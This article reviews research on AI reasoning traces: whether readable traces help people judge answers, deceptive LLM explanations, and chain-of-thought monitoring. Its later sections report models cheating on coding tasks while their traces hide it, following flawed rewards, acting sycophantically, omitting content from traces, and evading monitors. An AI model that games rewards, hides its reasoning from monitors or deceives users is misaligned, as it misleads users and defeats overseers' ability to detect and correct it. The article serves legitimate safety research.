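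On graduate-level science questions with planted errors, the correlation fell from 0.77 to −0.09 after adjusting for length. Roytburg and colleagues think this is because the small models lacked the necessary knowledge. A small model can redo arithmetic that the trace spells out, but without knowledge of the chemistry, it can't distinguish a clearly written false claim about a reaction from a true one.

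## Checking whether readable reasoning helps people decide when to trust an answer

Finding one wrong step in a model's reasoning can be enough for a person to decide whether to trust the answer. They don't have to know which steps influenced the model, which people judge poorly. A readable trace might make a wrong step easier to find, or it might just make the answer more convincing.

A useful reasoning trace should lead people to accept right answers more often and wrong answers less often. Asking people how much they trust the answer can't show whether it does this. In this invented example, people decide whether to accept 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

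| What people see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 of 200 |
| Answer with a persuasive trace | 75 | 55 | 20 | 120 of 200 |
| Answer with an informative trace | 75 | 25 | 50 | 150 of 200 |

The persuasive trace raises acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 15 points, so people trust the model more but are no better at telling the two apart. The trace could still look helpful if the model were usually right. With 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones, people accepting answers at the same rates would make 120 correct decisions without the trace and 144 with it. But people who accepted every answer without reading the trace would make 180 correct decisions.

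### Traces, summaries and explanations written afterwards

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured separately how often people accepted right and wrong answers. They gave high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of the participants could follow the problems but not solve them. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups had about 25 people.

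| What the group saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| The full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| An explanation of why the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

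In the paper's table, traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. This is a better result for traces than the one in the abstract, which says they made people accept answers whether or not they were correct. Explanations that argued only for the answer did raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though by more for right ones.

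These differences are uncertain. Seeing the trace instead of only the answer improved the difference between the two rates by about 15 points, but the standard error of that improvement is about 10 points even if every judgment was independent. The study therefore gives weak evidence that traces help, and no good evidence that they make people accept more wrong answers.

Summaries did slightly worse than full traces, although the gap could be chance. If people needed easier reading, summaries should have done better. A summary can be easy to read because it leaves out the part that needs checking. In one printed example, the full trace works through an integral step by step, while the summary only mentions "the necessary calculations" and gives the result.

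Palod and colleagues also asked whether the reasoning had helped participants understand how the model reached its answer. The published percentages for the full traces correspond to these counts:

| Participant's opinion of the trace | Judgments | Answer was right | Participant accepted the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 113 | 62 (55%) | 98 (87%) |
| Not helpful | 87 | 38 (44%) | 31 (36%) |

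Answers were right somewhat more often when the trace seemed helpful, but acceptance rose far more than that justified. (Participants gave this opinion after judging the answer, so accepting an answer may also have made its trace seem more helpful.)

Participants called 83.0% of the one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the full traces. Yet a different model had written those explanations afterwards, from just the question and the answer. Similarly, in a study by Bhambri and colleagues, people rated summaries and explanations written afterwards as more faithful than DeepSeek-R1's own, less readable traces. A text that reads well can therefore seem like a better account of the model's reasoning than the trace itself.

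### More trust without better performance

A larger study found that summaries raised trust without improving people's work. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems like those on the US law school admission test. One group saw the model's answers, another saw answers with summaries of the reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning trace and could then press a button for the answer. The researchers chose problems on which their models performed equally well, answering about half correctly.

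People who saw summaries trusted the model more and found it more pleasant to use, but solved no more problems than people who saw only answers. Both groups used GPT-5, so the comparison is fair. People who saw full traces did worse, but their traces came from a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, and they had to press a button to see the answer. Either difference could have contributed. All three groups greatly overestimated how many problems they had solved.

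### Finding mistakes in the reasoning

The best evidence in favor of readable traces comes from a test of how well people spot errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through classes at their university and showed them GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual or logic problems, in six formats. All the original answers were correct, and the researchers planted one mistake in some of the traces.

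| Format | Easy to understand (out of 5) | Planted mistakes located | Correct traces wrongly flagged | Chosen as overall favorite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step trace | 4.12 | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Direct answer | 3.66 | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 3.62 | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| One of several traces that agree | 3.61 | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Series of smaller problems | 3.28 | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
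| General template, then solution | 3.08 | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

The ordinary trace was the easiest to understand and the best for finding mistakes, with the fewest false alarms. But people also found 90.5% of the mistakes in the series of smaller problems, even though they rated it the second hardest to understand. Their favorite format, the plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for finding mistakes, so asking people which format they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

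Each participant checked only one trace per format for mistakes, so each format had at most 50 judgments, split between correct and altered traces. For example, the false alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would match 2 and 5 false alarms out of 26. The ease ratings came from a different problem than the error-spotting results, and only from traces with right answers. The study suggests that some formats make mistakes easier to find, but it did not test whether people then reject wrong answers.

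In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 68 people whether they would accept a model's answers to fact-checking questions. Each person saw six questions, with a short written rationale for each answer. Half of the rationales contained a planted flaw, and some ended with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

People accepted 94% of the answers with sound rationales and 86% of those with flawed ones, so some of them noticed the flaws and took them into account. The added sentence affected acceptance at least as much. People accepted 96% of answers when the model sounded confident, 91% when it expressed neither confidence nor doubt, and 84% when it sounded unsure. Confidence can be useful information, but here the researchers assigned it regardless of whether the rationale was sound.

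Rejecting more answers was not clearly an improvement. In the printed example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed rationale puts Miami in California, then places it on the Atlantic and reaches the right answer, no. A reader who rejected that answer because of the flaw would be wrong. The experiment is better evidence that people react to flawed reasoning than that reading it helps them identify wrong answers.

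### Deceptive explanations

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that an explanation can mislead people, from a preregistered experiment with 589 participants and 11,780 ratings. Participants rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, which was sometimes deceptive, and could then change their ratings. Some saw only a label, such as "This is false", while others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, an older model.

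The coefficients in the paper's statistical model give these average ratings after the feedback:

| Headline | Feedback | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Honest | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| False | Honest | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| True | Deceptive | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False | Deceptive | 2.39 | 2.64 |

Honest explanations slightly widened the gap in believability between true and false headlines, from 1.94 to 2.16 points. Deceptive labels reduced the gap to 0.22, and deceptive explanations reversed it, so that people found false headlines slightly more believable than true ones. Explanations thus strengthened the label's effect whether the label was honest or deceptive. In a separate test with trivia statements, however, explanations did not clearly add to the effect of deceptive labels.

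However, readers had some ability to judge what to trust. Danry and colleagues compared logically valid explanations, which would establish the label if true, with invalid ones, which would not. A made-up example of an invalid explanation, for a headline about a city banning bicycles, is "This is true because many people in the city own bicycles."

False headlines received an average rating of 2.58 with valid deceptive explanations and 2.35 with invalid ones. This reduction was statistically significant relative to the effect of invalidity in honest explanations (p = 0.02). The rating with invalid explanations was about the same as with a deceptive label alone, so the bad argument seems to have added nothing. The experiment didn't train people in logic, so it is encouraging that validity made a difference.

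This protection was incomplete. When people received deceptive feedback that a true headline was false, valid and invalid explanations had almost the same effect, with average ratings of 2.48 and 2.46. A valid argument can also start from a false claim, which checking its logic won't reveal. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not clearly more resistant to deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation.

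### Whether ease of reading is the cause

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for the ease with which someone takes in information. People can mistake this ease for a sign that a statement is true or that they understand it. Fernandes and colleagues cite work by Fisher and Oppenheimer in which fluent explanations made people feel they understood more without improving their comprehension.

Processing fluency, or how easy something is to take in, could explain why a smooth trace makes an answer more convincing, but none of these experiments separates it from the content of the reasoning. Fernandes and colleagues found that seeing reasoning was linked to people overestimating their own performance, and that how pleasant people found the system statistically accounted for part of this link. The researchers consider this consistent with processing fluency, but they did not vary how easy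 the same reasoning was to read, and people can find a system pleasant for other reasons.

The other studies also leave the question open. Palod and colleagues' summaries were shorter than the traces but also contained less information. The six formats that Lim and colleagues compared differed in length, wording and detail. Sun and colleagues changed how confident the model sounded, not how easy it was to understand. Danry and colleagues kept length and reading level similar across their conditions, so ease of reading is a less likely explanation for their results. This suggests that the content of an explanation probably matters even when its readability does not change.

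A direct test would use two versions of each trace, one written clearly and the other clumsily, with the same steps and errors. Some people would see the clear version and others the clumsy one, for both right and wrong answers. If clarity raised acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, it would be persuading people without helping them tell the two apart. If it mostly helped them reject wrong answers, that would be a good reason to want readable traces.

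### Designs that help people reject wrong answers

In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted wrong answers least often. They also accepted right answers more often than participants who saw only the answer, so they weren't simply more suspicious. Their overall accuracy was significantly higher than that of the answer-only group (p = 0.032), but no better than that of participants who saw full traces. The arguments against an answer can be weak. For one correct solution, they listed possible mistakes with the method, such as forgetting to halve a result, but didn't identify any that the model had made.

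Sources and visible contradictions can help too. In a preregistered 2025 experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that explanations increased people's reliance on a model's answers, while sources and inconsistent explanations reduced their reliance on wrong answers. As in the experiment on invalid explanations, people gave less weight to reasoning with a visible fault. A developer who edits contradictions out of a trace to make it read better could therefore remove a useful warning.

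*PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that breaks an answer about research papers into claims and links each one to evidence. After using the tool, people trusted the model less but relied on its answers just as much. They found the interface cluttered, and the limited time in the study may have discouraged them from checking the evidence.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. Danry and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people had limited access to an AI's recommendations about food and had to draw their own conclusions. This reduced their overreliance on the AI, but they found it more demanding. Danry and colleagues also describe an experiment in which an AI phrased its feedback as questions. People who saw these questions were better at recognizing logically flawed statements than people who saw explanations from an AI that was always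 right.

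## Using readability when monitoring a model

A monitor is a person or another model that watches an AI system for misbehavior by reviewing its actions and often its reasoning trace. The best argument for readability is that a monitor can't use a trace it can't follow, even if the trace fully describes the misbehavior. But the monitor may still miss misbehavior when reviewing a readable trace, because the trace may not mention it.

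Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a model's misbehavior from what it writes and does. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it slightly more broadly in its *Technical primer* (2026), to include honest mistakes.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) separates what a trace contains from what a monitor can get out of it. It compares a practical monitor, such as a language model, with an ideal one that knows the system perfectly. The benefit of reading the trace is

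δ = α_CoT − α_Prompt

Here α_CoT is the ideal monitor's accuracy when it has the trace, and α_Prompt is its accuracy when it has only the prompt. Suppose these are 95% and 70%, so the trace adds 25 percentage points. A practical monitor might reach only 80% if the trace is confusing. Clearer writing could recover some of the missing 15 points, but it couldn't raise the 95% without adding information.

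### Why monitoring needs less than full faithfulness

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that researchers can't measure faithfulness directly, because they can't yet interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. Monitoring is a narrower task. For example, a monitor can flag a trace that contains a plan to trick a user into giving the model access to their computer, even if the trace misstates or omits other reasons.

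Monitorability is also easier to test. Researchers can set up tasks in which they know whether the model misbehaved, then count how often the monitor is right.

Unlike faithfulness, though, monitorability depends partly on readability. The number row for 16/64 is faithful in what it shows, but a monitor that can't decode it gets no information from it.

Traces are most informative when the model can't do the task without them. Emmons and colleagues argue that on hard enough tasks, the model needs the trace to carry out the computation, so if a harmful act takes a lot of reasoning, some of that reasoning should appear in the text. On an easy task, the model may already have its answer and write a justification afterwards. The probe experiments by Boppana and colleagues are consistent with this.

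The argument applies only to misbehavior that requires reasoning. A model can agree with a user's bad idea to please them without reasoning first, so a monitor may find little sign of this in the trace.

### Legibility and coverage

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind use an LLM judge to score each trace from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility measures whether a person who speaks the same language as the user can follow the text. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the model's answer, apart from trivial steps.

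The instructions to the judge include several traces for one question, which asks for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. The final answer is 5 each time.

| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Full working from the Pythagorean theorem | 4 | 4 |
| Arithmetic from 3² + 4² to 5, without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5." | 4 | 2 |
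| Full working in German | 0 | 4 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |
| Full working, then a switch to an invented law that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

The third trace is easy to read, but it doesn't show where the 25 came from. Someone who didn't know the theorem could check that the square root of 25 is 5 and still not know whether that was the right calculation.

The German trace gets 0 for legibility because the question was in English. Emmons and colleagues chose this strict rule because they think a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language. A trace that a bilingual person would find clear can therefore get a low score, as with QwQ's passages in Chinese.

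The last trace rejects 5 and then answers 5, yet it gets a perfect score. Emmons and colleagues defend this by arguing that a monitor only needs the necessary reasoning to be somewhere in the text. That makes sense for detecting bad reasoning, but a perfect score doesn't mean that the whole trace is correct or consistent with the answer.

A high score also doesn't mean that the trace is faithful. The judge is instructed to look for the reasoning that the model needed, but it can assess only what a person would need. The answer-key trace for 16/64 would therefore score as well as the common-factor trace.

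### How five models scored

Emmons and colleagues first tested the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a chemistry problem with a trace that a person had judged perfect. They made versions with increasingly flowery or nonsensical wording, and others with more and more of the working removed. They revised the judge's instructions until its scores matched the ones they expected, so the match is not independent evidence.

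A larger test used real traces from hard questions that the model had answered correctly. To reduce legibility, the researchers encoded the traces, rewrote them in a fictional language or replaced their words with nonsense. Legibility fell from nearly 100% of the maximum to between 0% and 50%. To reduce coverage, they deleted random paragraphs, an important step or the entire trace. Coverage fell considerably, but the remaining text often stayed highly legible. So the judge can detect large gaps in text that reads well, but this test doesn't show how often it would miss the subtler gaps that models leave naturally.

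Emmons and colleagues then scored five models on very hard questions, including ones from GPQA, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. They used only correct answers, because a model that fails may write a confused trace for reasons unrelated to transparency.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
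| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

No trace scored below 2 out of 4 for legibility. Most deductions were for repetitive or convoluted text. The results were similar with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, though Qwen3-235B's legibility fell to 93.6%.

The average scores may make gaps in coverage look rarer than they are. Qwen3-235B averaged 95.3%, which would mean almost 19% of its traces were incomplete if each of those scored 3 out of 4, or about 5% if each scored 0. Some of the gaps were serious. Qwen3-235B sometimes seemed to guess a crucial step and hide the guess, and some of DeepSeek-R1's traces lacked most of the necessary calculations.

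Coverage also depends on the judge's ability. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the judge implicitly decides which steps are too obvious to need writing down. This may be why GPT-OSS-120B scored well here but near the bottom in the test of whether small models could continue its reasoning.

Emmons and colleagues present the scores as an early warning for developers, not proof of safety. They measured how models write by default and did not test models that were trying to hide something. A fall in legibility would be a good reason to investigate, but a high score rules out only one way monitoring can fail.

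### What reading the trace adds to watching actions

If traces were mostly decoration, a monitor could ignore them and watch what the model did. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations that test this in three ways:

- The researchers change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the trace why the model's behavior changed.
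- They choose a problem with few possible solutions, such as one that requires a certain theorem, and check whether a monitor can identify which solution the model used.
- They measure a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and check whether a monitor can predict it.

For some comparisons, OpenAI scored monitors with G-mean², which multiplies the share of positive cases a monitor flags by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest work.

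In almost every setting, monitors that read traces did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Giving monitors more time to reason also helped more when they could read the trace. This is the best evidence that readable traces are worth having, because a monitor that couldn't follow them would lose most of that advantage. However, OpenAI did not compare clear and confusing versions of the same trace, so the advantage comes from the trace as a whole and not from readability alone.

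Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. This takes more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A developer who shortens traces to make them pleasant to read may therefore remove information that a monitor needs.

Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped. The benefit was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's answer, not the new trace. This fits Young's finding that traces mentioned hints far more often than final answers did.

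Monitoring worked less well for sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI reported very low monitorability on Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can detect reasoning about sycophancy. This may be because sycophancy takes so little reasoning.

### Reasoning without writing

Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that monitorability might be fragile, and evidence from 2026 supports that warning. A model that can solve harder problems without a reasoning trace has less need to write its reasoning down.

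AISI measured this ability with math problems in December 2026. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model AISI tested could solve only those that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models took.

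For the 2025 scores, Emmons and colleagues chose questions that they thought models couldn't answer without a reasoning trace, including some from AIME, a competition that allows three hours for 15 problems, or an average of 12 minutes each. A model like GPT-6 Astra may be able to solve many of these problems without writing out any reasoning, so a clear AIME solution from it would be much weaker evidence of how it found the answer. The test needs harder questions as models improve.

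Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that monitorability improves as models get better at predicting text during pretraining, the first stage of training. Some changes to a model's architecture also improve it.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with text prediction and cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model passes text through the same layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can do more reasoning without writing anything.

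### Control over what the trace contains

A model could also make its trace less informative by leaving things out. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that models were bad at this. The researchers gave 13 models benchmark problems with instructions about the trace, such as avoiding certain keywords or using only lowercase letters. The models followed these instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. They often wrote that they were failing to comply and then continued to fail.

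Control was harder when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold as a small open model was trained on math with reinforcement learning. But in November, Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. Both results could be right, because the effect may depend on the model and on what the training rewards. The March result is therefore no reason to expect more reinforcement learning to keep traces informative.

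According to 凤凰网, AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content from a trace, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the result shows that they can omit content but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

Pachocki and colleagues call unwritten reasoning and control over traces imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that as models become more capable, they will become harder to monitor through their traces. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues similarly found in AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

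More direct measurements give the same result. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for Astra, which reports that the model's traces contain less incriminating information about misbehavior than those of earlier models. Google DeepMind also reported lower monitorability for Gemini 4 Argon than for earlier versions. Recent models have evaded some monitors more often than earlier ones.

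AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. Traces can also contain information that would be hard to get any other way. In one trace, for instance, Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its chain of thought. This matters when deciding how far to trust test results.

### How a trace can stay readable and contain less

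Neither trend has to make the text harder to read. Suppose a model used to write out 20 steps of a calculation and can now do most of them internally. It might write, "By symmetry, both halves have the same area, so the total is 84." This sentence is clear, and the shorter trace may be more pleasant to read. The trace's coverage should fall, because the reader can't tell how the model calculated the area. But if the judge can do that calculation easily, it may treat the missing steps as trivial and give full marks.

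Control over the trace can be even harder to detect. Suppose a travel assistant's prompt contains a note to favor a certain hotel and an instruction not to mention the note. The assistant recommends the hotel because of the note, but its trace compares prices, locations and reviews and makes a reasonable case for the choice. A reader could follow every sentence and reach the recommendation from the text alone, so legibility and coverage could both be perfect even though the trace omits the note, which is what a monitor most needs to know about.

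A model's traces can become more readable while a monitor catches less of its misbehavior. Suppose 80% of the traces in which an older model misbehaves contain evidence of it, and a monitor can follow 95% of those. The monitor can then catch at most 76% of the misbehavior (0.80 × 0.95). If only 50% of such traces from a newer model contain evidence, but the monitor can follow 99% of those, it can catch at most about 50%. The minimum share of misbehavior it misses roughly doubles, from 24% to about 50%.

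Someone who relies on monitoring therefore has to keep testing it on cases where the model's behavior is known, as OpenAI's evaluations do, and repeat those tests for each new model. The decline may be partly reversible, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports that rewarding traces for being informative about the model's output improved monitorability in their tests.

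## Checking what happens when readable reasoning is rewarded

A developer who finds readable traces useful may start to reward readability as well as measure it, which could weaken the link between readability and good reasoning.

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, in writing about monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) cites his observation, now known as Goodhart's law, that a pattern in data tends to break down when people try to use it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularized it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, give an example from Hanoi in 1902, where the government paid people for each rat tail they handed in. People began farming rats, and the city ended up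 with more of them.

Pressure on reasoning traces can arise in three ways. A developer can pick the highest-scoring of several traces without changing the model, or train the model on the score. Training meant to reward something else can also change the traces.

### Picking the best-scoring trace

Selection is the mildest pressure because it only returns traces the model would have written anyway. To estimate its effect, suppose step validity varies between traces with a standard deviation of 1, and a readability score equals validity plus unrelated noise with a variance of 3. The score then has a variance of 4, so its standard deviation is 2 and its correlation with validity is 0.5.

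If validity and noise are both normally distributed, the best score among 16 traces is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.53 points. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for how much of this gain comes from validity. The share is the variance of validity divided by the sum of the variances of validity and noise, which is 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter. The selected trace is therefore about 0.88 standard deviations more valid than average, compared with 1.77 if traces were selected on validity itself.

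In this setting, the gain always equals the correlation times what perfect selection would achieve:

| Traces to choose from | Selecting on validity itself | Score with a correlation of 0.5 | Score with a correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 0.59 |

Selecting by even a weak score therefore helps somewhat, but it makes the improvement look larger than it is. The highest of 16 scores is 1.77 standard deviations above the average score, whether the correlation is 0.5, 0.25 or zero. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues selected traces by Alignment Score, the score rose by about eight points but accuracy hardly changed.

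The example also assumes that the noise is normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the target, the correlation between score and target becomes negative among the highest scores. Suppose an LLM judge gives its top score to one trace in 100 for a bad reason, such as a confident tone. The chance of at least one such trace is 15% among 16 traces and 92% among 256, so choosing from more traces can make the selected one worse.

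### Training on the score

Selecting among a model's traces doesn't change them, but training the model on the score changes which traces it writes, and this can destroy the correlation that made the score useful. Here is an invented example with 100 traces, before and after a developer rewards readability.

| | Readable before | Unreadable before | Readable after | Unreadable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
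| Valid | 40 | 20 | 57 | 3 |
| Invalid | 10 | 30 | 38 | 2 |

Before training, 80% of the readable traces are valid, compared with 40% of the unreadable ones, and the correlation between readability and validity is 0.41. After training, 60% of each group is valid and the correlation is zero. The model reasons just as well as before and its traces are much easier to read, but readability no longer helps predict whether a trace is valid. The original correlation may have existed because careful reasoning tends to produce clear text. Training on clarity rewards the text directly, and a model can make its text clearer without reasoning more carefully.

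Gao and colleagues measured a similar effect for general ratings of a model's responses. Human ratings are expensive, so they let a large reward model, which scores text according to what people are likely to prefer, stand in for people. They then trained smaller models to predict its preferences, and optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The large model's scores rose at first and then fell, both when Gao and colleagues picked the best of many responses and when they used reinforcement learning. For picking the best response, this formula fits the large model's score:

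R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the original model and the selected responses, so it grows with the number of responses to choose from. The constants α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Normally distributed noise alone could not cause this fall, because it would only make the gains smaller. Training the smaller reward models on more data reduced the problem.

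DeepSeek ran into the same problem in a real training run. When it used a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the trained model's results on coding problems fell. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek therefore limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek's reward for consistent language worked better. It was the share of words in the target language, from 0 to 1, added directly to the other rewards. If a right answer earns 1 point, a right answer with a trace that is 80% English gets 1.8, while a wrong answer with an all-English trace gets 1. But if all 16 attempts at a question are right, only the language share differs. Dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards then gives a small difference as much weight as a large one.

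DeepSeek tested this reward on a model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the traces mixed languages more and more as training went on, but with it they stayed consistent. Math performance was about the same and coding performance was slightly worse, which seems acceptable in exchange for traces that users can read. The reward worked because it measured almost exactly what DeepSeek wanted, text in one language. This result doesn't show that the traces also became more valid or faithful, since nonsense in English would earn the full reward.

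Penalizing suspect reasoning is riskier. In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that this can remove signs of misbehavior from a model's traces without stopping the misbehavior. At first, the penalty led the model to solve more coding tasks honestly. With more training, it still cheated on a significant share of tasks, but its traces no longer revealed this. The traces described sensible ideas and files to check, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect cheating.

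The penalized model did cheat less than a model trained without the penalty. But the unpenalized model's traces openly stated its plans to cheat, which would have let a developer find the problem and fix its cause. The researchers knew what was happening only because they had chosen tasks where they could detect cheating without relying on the traces. They concluded that it may be safer to leave traces unrestricted and use them only for monitoring, even if the resulting model is slightly less capable. DeepSeek's safety reward for R1 covered the trace as well as the final answer, which could create a similar pressure.

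Wording can also mislead automated judges after training. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewording the reasoning, without changing anything else, can make them pass more failed work.

### Pressure that nobody intended

Developers who decide not to train on reasoning traces can still do so by mistake. OpenAI discovered that graders in some of its reinforcement learning runs had been able to see the traces, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. Anthropic made a similar mistake that affected 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

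OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little harm. Seeing the trace had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, mostly agreed, but pointed out that these measurements might not reveal a rare but important change. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. That would be about 15 in every million attempts overall. (Redwood's review gives ten times this figure, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the desire while its overall monitorability score stayed the same.

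Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that later models could partly inherit obscured reasoning if developers begin training them on an earlier model's reasoning traces.

Even a grader that never sees the trace can change it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR conference, identifies two ways this happens:

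- The same model writes the trace and the output. If it learns to make its outputs look safe, it may generalize and make its traces look safe too.
- The output depends on the trace that comes before it. If safe-looking traces more often lead to safe-looking outputs, training reinforces those traces along with the outputs.

To illustrate the second point, suppose a model writes candid traces half the time and bland ones the other half. The grader passes the output after 60% of the candid traces and 90% of the bland ones. The average reward is 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.43. After subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, bland traces score about +0.35 on average and candid ones about −0.35. Training therefore makes bland traces more common, even though the grader has no information about the traces.

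The paper introduces two remedies for these effects, which together gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. In principle, a developer could weaken the second effect by letting the reward for an output change only how the model writes outputs, not how it writes traces. The first effect would be harder to stop this way, because the same model still writes both.

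A flawed reward can cause a related problem. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on three tasks in which the reward favored something other than what the prompt asked for. One task set a word limit in the prompt but rewarded responses that exceeded it. In another, the model had to compare two equally good responses, and the reward favored Gemini's over Claude's. The third rewarded code that passed some tests but failed at least one.

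Models trained on the flawed reward learned to do what earned it in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on a correct reward. In their traces, they often still reasoned about the original task. For example, a model could reason about staying within the word limit and then write three times as much. A monitor that read the traces flagged only 18% of the cases in which the model followed the flawed reward.

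By contrast, Baker and colleagues found that their model stated its plans to cheat when they neither rewarded nor penalized its reasoning traces. This may be because cheating on their coding tasks took some planning, whereas a model can write too much without planning to. The rewards in Yan and Hewitt's tasks also contradicted the prompt more directly than most accidental flaws would, so 18% may be a pessimistic figure for ordinary training.

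In their remedy, another language model looks at high- and low-scoring responses and guesses what the reward favors, so the developer doesn't need to know about the flaw. The researchers add this description to the prompt during training. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. In one trace, the model then wrote that it needed to produce a buggy solution. The remedy depends on a good guess, though, and a model that mentions the description in its prompt might still leave out influences that nobody has described.

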